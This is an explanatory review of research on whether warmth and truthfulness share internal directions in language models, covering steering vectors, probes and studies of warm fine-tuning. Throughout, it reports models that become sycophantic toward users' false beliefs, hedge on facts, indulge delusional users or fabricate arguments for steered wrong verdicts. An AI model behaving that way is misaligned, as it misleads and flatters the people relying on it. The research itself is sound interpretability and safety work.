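# Are warmth and truthfulness encoded along shared directions inside language models?

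## What warmth, truthfulness and a direction mean, and how overlap is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Companies increasingly train the models behind their chatbots to sound warm because millions of people use them for advice, companionship and therapy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained this way make more factual errors and agree more often with users who are wrong. It is not obvious why, but one possible reason involves the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. If warmth and truthfulness share a direction, pushing the numbers towards one will also shift the other.

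There are three possible answers. Warmth and truthfulness may lie on a single internal scale, with the model using the same signal for approval of a person and belief in a claim. They may have separate directions, in which case something else must cause the errors of warm models. Or warmth may affect truthfulness indirectly, mainly through the model's tendency to agree with the user and its handling of emotion. It is hard to choose between these answers partly because "shared" has at least three meanings, each with its own test, and the tests can give conflicting results for the same model.

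### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into words and pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and revises those lists in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer and word position is called an activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives the dimensions of several small open models. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each.

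A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It reads the activation, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) likens it to a communication channel that all parts of the model share. Each layer adds to it twice. If xᵢ is the activation at word position i, the two steps, in a simplified version of the notation in *From Directions to Cones* (2025), are:

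yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

The first addition comes from several attention heads (32 per layer in Llama 2 7B Chat), which each move information from earlier words to the current one. The second comes from a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on one position at a time. In an example from the Oxford study, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. Before the model starts its answer, the heads have to bring both the subject of the question and the user's opinion to the last position. After the final layer, one more step turns the activation at that position into a score for every possible next word.

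Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. An experimenter can add to the stream in the same way, and most of the evidence on warmth and truth depends on such additions.

### Properties as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, properties of a text correspond to directions in this space, and the activation moves along a direction as the corresponding property gets stronger. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness, which a model might have. The activation for a text about kittens would lie much farther along it than the activation for a text about tax law. How far an activation h lies along a direction v of length 1 is given by their dot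 product, v·h, also called the coordinate of h along v. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that an activation is a sum of directions, each scaled by the strength of its property. The second is that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover the strength of each property. The second does not follow from the first, because when directions overlap, the strength of one property can affect the reading of another.

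Directions for different properties do overlap. A model has to represent far more properties than it has dimensions, and on the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, it does this by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This does little harm so long as few of the properties are active at once. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates the drawback with three independent concepts in a plane. They cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so changing one of them must change another. Some overlap between warmth and truth would therefore be unsurprising. To explain why warm models make mistakes, the overlap has to be larger than usual and has to affect what the model writes.

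### Finding a direction and pushing along it

There are two common ways to find a direction. The simpler is the difference of means. Collect the activations for a set A of warm responses and a set B of cold ones, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) computes its vectors for warmth and sycophancy this way. The method takes little compute, but it doesn't separate the intended trait from others that vary with it. If the warm responses are also shorter or contain more exclamation marks, v will partly encode those differences too.

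The other way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. It learns from activations with labels such as "true statement" or "false statement", finding weights w that make w·h high for one label and low for the other. These weights form a direction. Training the probe does not change the model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses ordinary logistic regression as its probe and repeats the training with shuffled labels to see how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn. This check is useful because a classifier with 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples can fit almost any set of labels.

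The difference of means and a probe usually give different directions, even on the same data. This is because a probe puts less weight on dimensions where activations scatter widely around their averages, while the difference of means ignores this scatter. So a model's "truth direction" depends somewhat on how researchers look for it.

Once there is a direction, steering means adding it to the activation while the model generates text. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, write the formula as

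h′ = h + αv

where v has length 1 and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. In this role v is a steering vector. The size of α means little on its own: Kelkar and colleagues settled on 2,000 for Google's Gemma 2 27B but on 200 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are much shorter at the layer in question. Raj gets round this by stating each push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation.

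A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait or a role. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and later papers mostly follow it. The version in *Persona Matters* (2026) uses two sets of instructions, one that encourages a trait and one that elicits its opposite, with five wordings each. The model answers 20 questions under both sets. A second model grades the answers, and any that score below 50 out of 100 for the trait or for coherence are discarded. The experimenter averages the activations over all the words of each remaining response and takes the difference between the means of the two sets. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method on a larger scale, for 240 traits and for 275 roles such as editor and jester, with 1,200 responses for each role. An emotion vector comes from a similar comparison, but the texts are stories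 in which a character feels the emotion.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists both steering and monitoring as uses of persona vectors. To monitor a trait, one computes each activation's coordinate along the vector and watches for drift.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that steering a model with a trait's vector strengthens some traits much more than others. They built vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy was among the traits that rose most. Empathy hardly moved because both models already showed it strongly. It scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained at most 10 points under the strongest steering. If adding a warmth vector to a modern chatbot doesn't reduce its truthfulness, the reason may be that the chatbot barely became warmer, so its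 warmth needs to be measured too.

### Warmth, three parts of truthfulness, and sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues call a model warm to the extent that its responses give users the impression of good intentions, as signalled by trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. The idea comes from the stereotype content model in social psychology, where warmth, or whether someone seems to intend help or harm, is one of the basic dimensions on which people judge each other. Warmth in this sense is something readers infer, not a feeling inside the program. A "warmth direction" is only a line along which responses that strike readers as warm differ from those that do not.

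Truthfulness covers three things that need to be distinguished. Accuracy is whether the answer is correct. The truth representation is the internal signal that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Honesty is whether the model says what it internally represents as true. These can differ. For example, a model may agree with a user who thinks that London is the capital of France, even though it internally represents that claim as false. Its answer is then inaccurate and dishonest, but its truth representation is correct.

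| Model's answer | What the internal signal marks as true | Accurate? | Truth representation correct? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes | yes | yes |
| London | Paris | no | yes | no |
| London | London | no | no | yes |
| Paris | London | yes | no | no |

The last row would describe a model that has the fact wrong and goes along with a user who has it right. With two candidate answers, any two of the last three columns determine the other. So when a warm model answers "London", either its truth representation has gone wrong, or the representation is fine and the answer departs from it. We can't tell which from accuracy scores alone.

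Models vary on these properties separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first gave a model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, then asked it about the same fact several times without pressure to establish its belief, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more correct beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The paper uses "accuracy" for the correctness of the belief, whereas the Oxford study uses it for the correctness of the answer. It also infers belief from what a model says without pressure and doesn't examine activations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a system assesses as true, so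 claims about a model's honesty depend on how well researchers can read its representation of truth.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in a way that sacrifices truth or good judgment. It is distinct from both warmth and falsehood, though it can look like a combination of the two. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for it in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must have expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the response must shift towards it, and the shift must compromise factual grounding, scrutiny or due correction. Friendliness alone meets none of these conditions. If a user says that the capital of France is London, a curt "Yes, London" is sycophantic but cold, while a kind explanation that the answer is Paris is warm and not sycophantic. A response can also meet all three conditions without a factual error, as lavish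 praise for a weak business plan may do. A model that gets the date of a battle wrong when the user has offered no opinion is mistaken but not sycophantic.

In practice, warmth and agreement are harder to separate. The warm style in the Oxford training data included validating language along with empathy and informality, and validating someone is close to agreeing with them. A warmth direction extracted from such text may already contain a good deal of agreement.

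### Three tests of sharing

The first test compares the directions themselves. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Suppose that in some model the warmth and truth directions, both of length 1, have a cosine of 0.3. In a plane, warmth could be (1, 0) and truth roughly (0.3, 0.95). Steering by adding 4 units of warmth moves the activation by (4, 0), which also raises its truth coordinate by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, even though the intent was to change only warmth.

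Whether a shift of 1.2 is large depends on how far apart true and false statements normally lie on that coordinate. If the gap is 2 units, the shift covers more than half of it, but if the gap is 50, the shift is negligible. The sign also affects what kind of errors the shift could produce. At +0.3, added warmth shifts everything towards the "true" side, including a user's false claim, which might make the model more willing to accept it. At −0.3, it would shift true statements towards "false".

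To interpret a cosine, we also need to know how large it would be by chance. Two random directions in a plane can easily have a cosine of 0.3, but in thousands of dimensions they almost never do. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. Take two random vectors of length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages zero, so its typical size is 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times larger, too large to arise by chance between random directions, even though the angle is still about 73 degrees. However, real activations are not spread evenly in all directions,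 so the overlap between two unrelated properties can exceed 1/√d.

The second test is to train a probe for one property and check whether its scores also vary with the other. If a truth probe gives systematically different scores to warm and cold versions of the same true statement, its scores depend on warmth. This test can disagree with the cosine test because it measures the shift along the probe's direction relative to the scatter in scores. If the average warm and cold activations lie 10 units apart, and the line between them has a cosine of only 0.05 with the probe's direction, the average score shifts by 0.5. If scores typically scatter by 0.1, that shift is five times the scatter, and the truth probe will separate warm from cold almost perfectly. With a cosine of 0.3 the shift is 3 units, but if the scatter is 10, the probe will barely separate them.

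The third test is to steer one property and measure the other in what the model writes, for example by adding the warmth vector and counting wrong answers. If wrong answers increase, the two properties are entangled, meaning that changing one inside the model also changes the other. This is the only one of the three tests that measures behaviour. Its result can also depend on which property is steered, whereas the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. Ogasawara and colleagues found that subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered the model's warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5, but adding a warmth vector left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5 against 85.0. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, as sycophancy had little room to rise.

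Steering needs its own chance baseline, because any large enough change to a model's activations may alter its behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues tested random vectors of the same strength. These barely affected sycophancy in Gemma but noticeably reduced it on average in Qwen, so part of the apparent effect of any meaningful vector in Qwen may come simply from adding a vector of that strength.

### How the tests disagree

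The cosine between two directions only weakly predicts how steering along one affects the other's behaviour. Raj studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination but not warmth, in four models. Steering each behaviour while measuring the other six, at seven depths, gave 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between the cosine of two directions and the effect of one on the other was 0.29, and it fell to 0.04 when Raj compared only the sizes, ignoring the signs. The cosine therefore gives some indication of whether the second behaviour will increase or decrease, but almost nothing about by how much.

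Near-perpendicular vectors can have very similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues steered with persona vectors for critical roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and on average got 68% (Gemma) and 98% (Qwen) of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector achieved, although no role vector had a cosine with that vector above 0.17 in absolute value. They call this nearly orthogonal, which is a fair description of the angle, but it is also compatible with an overlap of about ten times chance. The same cosine can therefore support calling the vectors separate or related, depending on what it is compared with. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, from steering models to admit in their written reasoning that they had used a hint. Vectors found by optimisation had cosines of at most 0.04 with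 vectors found by averaging, and worked about as well. Vectors with higher cosines can also have little effect. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of questions had cosines between 0.30 and 0.64, but steering with them did little or nothing on most of the questions.

A probe can detect truth along a direction even when steering along that direction fails to change the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activations down into 16,384 component features. Some features that weighed heavily in the probe also influenced the model's answers, and removing these flipped between 13% and 27% of its true-or-false verdicts. Removing an equal number that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The model seems to make little use of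 much of the information a truth probe picks up. If warm phrasing affected the probe through features the model makes little use of, the probe's truth score would change while the model's answers stayed the same.

Steering can succeed with a direction that fails as a probe, because a direction that changes a model's output may not distinguish its inputs. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the example of a direction that switches the verb a model writes from singular to plural but doesn't register whether the text it read was singular or plural. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that a working steering vector can be used to control the model's output, but further evidence is needed to show that the model represents the concept by that direction.

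Steering could also show entanglement for a more ordinary reason, even if the warmth and truth directions were exactly perpendicular. A push towards warmth at layer 15 might strengthen the tendency to agree at layer 20, which might then change "Paris" to "London" in the answer. A truth probe might still mark Paris as the capital.

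## The finding that raised the question: chatbots trained to be warm make more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models on warm text, rather than adding vectors to their activations, and then counted the models' mistakes. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

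### Making the warm models

The training text came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share. The researchers sampled equally from six categories (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other) to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style, instructed to keep its meaning and facts unchanged. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, prints the instructions in full. The researchers told GPT-4o to write in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, validation of feelings, contractions and an inclusive "we", but without emojis or making the reply much longer. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

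The researchers then fine-tuned each model to produce the warm replies, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. For the four open models they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the study compares each original model with its version after two passes.

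To measure warmth, the researchers used a score called SocioT. It asks how much more likely a text becomes, according to the small older model GPT-2, if a friend is speaking rather than a stranger:

warmth(text) = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The full SocioT score also uses lovers, mentors and idols on the warm side, and enemies, examiners and dictators on the cold side. It is a crude measure. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, had people rate replies for empathy one at a time and used the ratings to rank pairs of replies to the same question. SocioT agreed with the ranking on only 31% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. But empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and human raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also found the retrained models' replies warmer than the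 originals'. So the models did become warmer, though the score is a poor measure of how much.

The models answered 500 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a user were asking about a relative). They also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. All answers were in free text, and GPT-4o graded them. In the preprint's check of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human rater 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time. The grading was lenient, because GPT-4o was instructed to pass a reply if any part of it matched the right answer.

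The scoring may slightly exaggerate the effect in the Llama models because it leaves out refusals, except on disinformation, where refusing counts as correct. According to the preprint, the two original Llama models each refused more than 600 medical prompts, and their warm versions fewer than 60. If those prompts were harder than average, the warm versions were scored on a harder set of prompts than the originals.

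### How much accuracy fell

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for task and model. Relative to each task's starting error rate, the increase is about 60%.

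The researchers then added to each question a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness ("Nothing seems to be going right") and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

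In another set of prompts, the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user expressed an emotion as well. Sycophancy towards the user's belief accounts for only roughly 4 of the 11 points, because the warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief.

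Some models lost much more accuracy than others through warm training. The table shows each model's loss in percentage points across the four tasks. These figures come from the preprint, whose totals differ only slightly from the published ones.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
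| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, Llama 8B lost almost no accuracy and Mistral Small lost 15 points. The effect of sadness comes from the Llama and Qwen models. In Mistral Small and GPT-4o, the gap was smaller with a sad user than with a plain question. In the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warm training makes chatbots up to 30% less accurate. In the table's averages over tasks, only Qwen 32B comes near that figure, and only when the user is both sad and wrong.

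Errors on plain questions are the most relevant to whether warmth and truthfulness share directions, because the user has offered no opinion for the model to agree with. Some of these errors look like a reluctance to take sides. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, an original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while a warm model replied that "some folks believe they were authentic" and others have doubts. A question about a conspiracy theory may hint at what the user thinks, but a medical exam question usually doesn't, and errors rose most on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. That rise is hard to explain if warm models make more errors only because they agree with users.

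### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the style of the text, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warm models two tests of general ability: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This rules out a general loss of knowledge or reasoning in the other four. It also fits the idea that a warm model still has the right answer internally, but confirming that would require examining its activations.

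Another possible explanation is that training weakened the models' safeguards, making them more likely to repeat conspiracy theories. This is unlikely for these five models, because the warm and original versions refused harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset at similar rates, but other models may differ. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four smaller models on warm rewrites from the same collection, and two of them complied with harmful requests more often than before.

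Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors, even though a shorter reply has less room for the right answer. Warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877. Each extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference accounts for less than half a point. With length held constant, warm training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

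In the most important control, cold fine-tuning, the researchers had the replies in the same conversations rewritten in a concise, emotionally neutral style, then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So neither these conversations nor fine-tuning itself is enough to produce the errors. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker than the other two because its cold version became unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate than the warm one.

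Finally, the researchers told three models to be warm in a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation), without changing their weights. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. In the preprint, Llama 70B even improved by 4.4 points on plain questions. Shi and colleagues also found mixed results when they gave the same prompt to two other models. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini fell from 73% to 62% while Llama 8B rose slightly, but on MedQA Llama 8B fell from 55% to 43%. Some of GPT-4o mini's loss may come from the scoring, which required the exact answer and could mark a chatty paraphrase wrong. Where the drops are real, damage from fine-tuning can't be the cause, so the model must already have linked a warm manner with worse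 answers.

### Warm text, or just more training?

None of these controls trained a model on the same conversations with the original replies. Training on cold replies is a poor substitute because a concise, direct style may itself help on factual tests. According to the preprint, Llama 70B improved by 7 points on plain questions after cold training. If fine-tuning on ShareGPT lowers accuracy and a direct style raises it, the two effects could cancel out, and the cold models' accuracy would seem unchanged.

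To run the missing control, Shi and colleagues built a larger ShareGPT set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on it, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. Their tests included all four from the Oxford study, though they scored the disinformation set for honesty rather than accuracy. Averaged over the other three tests and the three models, accuracy was 65.7% before training, 59.3% after training on the original replies and 59.8% after training on the warm ones. The warm models lost about as much accuracy as the Oxford ones did, and so did the models trained on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ too much from the tests.

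This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. All three models were small, and the Oxford study's own small model was the one that lost general knowledge. Training also processed about five times as many conversations in total as in the Oxford study, at twice the learning rate, so there was more opportunity for ordinary forgetting. Most of the tests were multiple choice or required an exact answer, whereas the Oxford models wrote freely. The sycophancy test could hardly have detected an effect of warmth, because it used questions of opinion and the original Llama 8B already sided with the user 96% of the time.

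Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. This time, warm training left accuracy on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA unchanged in two models and lowered it by 2 to 3 points in the third. But the models also gained less warmth. On a five-point scale of empathy in counselling, Llama 8B's score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on ShareGPT. Its accuracy may have held up partly because its manner changed so little.

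An independent follow-up included a plain control and found that tone did matter, at least for a more extreme kind of agreement. The researcher took 2,500 ShareGPT questions, generated new replies with GPT-4o, and added 250 harmful requests with refusals so that the models would keep refusing such requests. The researcher then trained separate versions of the model on plain replies, warm replies, cold replies, plain replies with emojis, and plain replies that opened with a compliment. Each version held ten-step conversations with another model playing an increasingly delusional user.

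The warm version went along with the delusions more than the plain one did, and the cold version less. Compliments may have slightly increased this tendency, while the effect of emojis was within the margin of error. A second benchmark of the same kind showed a similar trend. The evidence is thin because the first benchmark has only nine scripts and the models seemed more alike than different in the transcripts.

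The same researcher could not reproduce the Oxford finding on false beliefs. A wrong assertion from the user made answers worse on some questions but better on about as many others. TruthfulQA may be part of the reason, because its expected answers can be odd. On the question about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, "bad luck" is wrong and "you might knock something over" is right, so a model that only reports the superstition may be marked wrong. The researcher also worked without the original code and data, so the different result could come from differences in method.

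It is unclear whether training small models on warm text harms their factual accuracy more than training them on other ShareGPT text. For larger models, the cold control and the system prompts suggest that warmth itself reduces accuracy. A better test would combine plain replies, a model the size of Llama 70B and free-text answers, which none of these experiments does.

### What could link warmth to errors inside the model

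Even if warmth does cause the errors, the Oxford study can't show that warmth and truth share a direction, because it measured only what the models wrote. Fine-tuning is also much less precise than a steering vector. It changes many weights at once and teaches the model everything that distinguishes the new text, including its informality, brevity and validation of the user, any of which could have caused the errors.

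A shared direction is one possible explanation for the mistakes, because training a model to be warmer would then also shift its representation of truth. This could explain errors on plain medical questions, where there is nobody to please. But all five models became much warmer, while the drop in their accuracy on plain questions ranged from almost nothing to 15 points. If an overlap is responsible, it must either differ greatly between models or affect some models' answers much more than others'.

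The models may instead have learned from human writing that a warm tone often comes with a less direct answer, since people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. It fits the larger error gap with sad users, whose feelings a kind speaker would most want to spare, and the smaller gap with users who admire the model's expertise. It fits the results on medical questions less well. Steering with emotion vectors would test the role of emotion more directly than adding a sad sentence to a prompt.

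A related explanation is that warm speakers in the training data agree more. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the people who rate replies during a chatbot's original training may reward warmth over correctness. The warm rewrites could strengthen the link between warmth and agreement, since they validate the user and may contain few examples of friendly disagreement. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* reports some evidence that models have learned such a link.

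*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters, though OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was less sycophantic with more agreeable characters. Cheung and Yang changed the pairing in the data by rewriting the users in ShareGPT conversations as disagreeable and giving them warm, calming replies. All four models trained on this text became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests, but the experiment did not test whether they agreed with false beliefs.

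The rewrites may also have lost content. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but they checked only 50 of 3,667 replies (1.4%). If the warm versions tended to drop a qualification or blur a correction, the models would have learned to be vague as well as warm. However, the preprint seems to describe the cold replies as warm replies with the warmth removed. If so, any facts lost in the first rewriting would also be missing from the cold set, yet the cold models did not become less accurate, which counts against this explanation.

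The independent follow-up also raises the possibility that a model's opening words influence the rest of its answer. A reply that begins "I totally get where you're coming from" continues more naturally with agreement than with a correction. In that experiment, telling a model to start with a compliment had a stronger effect than training it on replies with a compliment added and the rest unchanged. That training taught the model to compliment the user without changing the rest of its answer.

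Several of these explanations could be true together, because some are about where the link came from and others are about how the model stores it. For example, if warm speakers in the training data usually agree, that might lead a model to store warmth and agreement along overlapping directions.

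## The view that one internal scale serves both approval and belief

If a model uses the same internal signal for "this is good" and "this is true", anything that makes it more approving will also make it more likely to accept a claim. Training it to be warmer would then directly make it more likely to accept false beliefs, even if it never learned to give in to people. There is good evidence that something like this signal exists, but most of it concerns which claims a model endorses, and those experiments did not measure warmth.

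### A sycophancy vector that changed factual answers

An early hint came from *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023), a short research post about Llama 2 7B before its chat training. The author used 5,000 pairs of texts from a sycophancy dataset made by Anthropic. In each pair, a person describes themselves, gives an opinion and asks whether the model agrees with a claim. The texts differ only in the final answer, which matches the person's opinion in one and contradicts it in the other. The difference in mean activations between the two kinds of text at layer 29 of 32 gave a sycophancy vector.

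These were questions of opinion, but the vector also affected answers to factual questions. Adding it lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. When asked where fortune cookies come from, the model answered "of course, China" with the vector added. With it subtracted, the model said the origin was a bit of a mystery, which is close to the reference answer. No user had expressed a view about fortune cookies, so the model was not agreeing with anyone in the conversation. The author suggests that the vector moves the model towards what people in general might believe or endorse.

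This is hard to interpret because TruthfulQA questions often have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literally true one, so any disturbance that moves the model off the popular answer may raise its score. One commenter suggested checking for this by steering with unrelated vectors, such as love versus hate, but the post reports no such control. Another commenter wondered whether the vector only changed how much the model relied on earlier text. The author thought this unlikely because the vector pointed away from words such as "truth" and "honesty" and towards "agree". Even so, the author inferred a common direction from behaviour alone. Later work directly compared truthful and sycophancy directions inside attention heads.

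### Finding the Valence-Assent Axis

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that language models make many kinds of judgement along one dominant direction, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. Valence is how good or bad something seems, and assent is the model's acceptance of a claim.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. They gave it 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", on 40 topics. They asked for its view both as a letter (A for support, B for oppose) and as a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). The researchers recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

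They then used principal component analysis to find the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Unlike a probe or a difference of means, this method doesn't use labels for which statements the model supported. The researchers applied it to 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. They picked layer 28 because the components from the two answer formats were most alike there, with a correlation of 0.761.

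At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance in the activations and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component's correlation with the choice exceeded 0.3 in absolute value. It makes sense that support and opposition dominated, since the statements were balanced between them and the model was about to state its choice. More surprisingly, the same direction also did well at sorting material unrelated to public policy.

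The researchers tested this by finding the first principal component in other tasks. In one, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. In another, it judged 100 statements about the order of letters, such as "a comes before b", as right or wrong. The researchers then compared each item's coordinate along the new axis with its coordinate along the judgement axis from the value statements. The correlation was 0.964 for words, 0.995 for letter-order statements and 0.988 for sums such as "1 + 2 = 4". Simple facts therefore fell in almost the same order along an axis found from opinions on social issues as along one found from the facts themselves.

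### What happens when the axis moves

Steering along the direction also changed what the model said. Pushing towards support made the model rate news headlines as more positive, whether it answered with a letter (M or N) or a number, and made it choose the positive word from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect". The push had no significant effect on 20 neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana" (the slope was 0.03, against 0.795 for pairs with a positive and a negative word), so it does more than disturb the model's choices at random.

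In some tasks, Lu and colleagues had models explain their reasoning before answering. The models judged whether one word comes before another alphabetically and answered 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA. The researchers pushed the activations towards either the correct or the incorrect answer. When pushed towards the incorrect answer, models often made up an argument for it. Qwen2.5 32B normally rejects the claim that "ice" comes before "house", but under a strong push towards "right", it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and accepted the claim. The 14B model was asked whether toads are frogs. Its explanation focused on their differences when the model was pushed towards "no" and on their shared classification when it was pushed towards "yes".

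Lu and colleagues use the term "coherent hallucination" for a false argument that supports the wrong verdict. In their fitted model, a full push towards the wrong answer, compared with no push, multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination relative to sound reasoning by about 11 in the alphabet task and about 20 in the factual task. They conclude that the axis sets the verdict and that the reasoning follows the verdict.

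But sometimes the model gave the correct facts and still reached the wrong verdict. When pushed hard towards "right", Qwen2.5 14B wrote that "h" comes before "i" and that "house" therefore comes before "ice", yet accepted the opposite claim. The odds of such contradictions rose by a factor of about 8 in one task and 15 in the other. In these cases the push changed the verdict without removing the knowledge, so the axis can't be the only place where the model stores the facts.

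Free-form writing showed a similar gap. The researchers asked the model to critically evaluate 30 contested statements, on topics from a four-day working week to whether aliens have visited Earth. As the push went from opposition to support, the model's conclusions changed more than its arguments did (slopes of 0.785 and 0.467). Its arguments also got worse at the extremes. Only 37% were still sound under the strongest push towards support, and 67% under the strongest push towards opposition.

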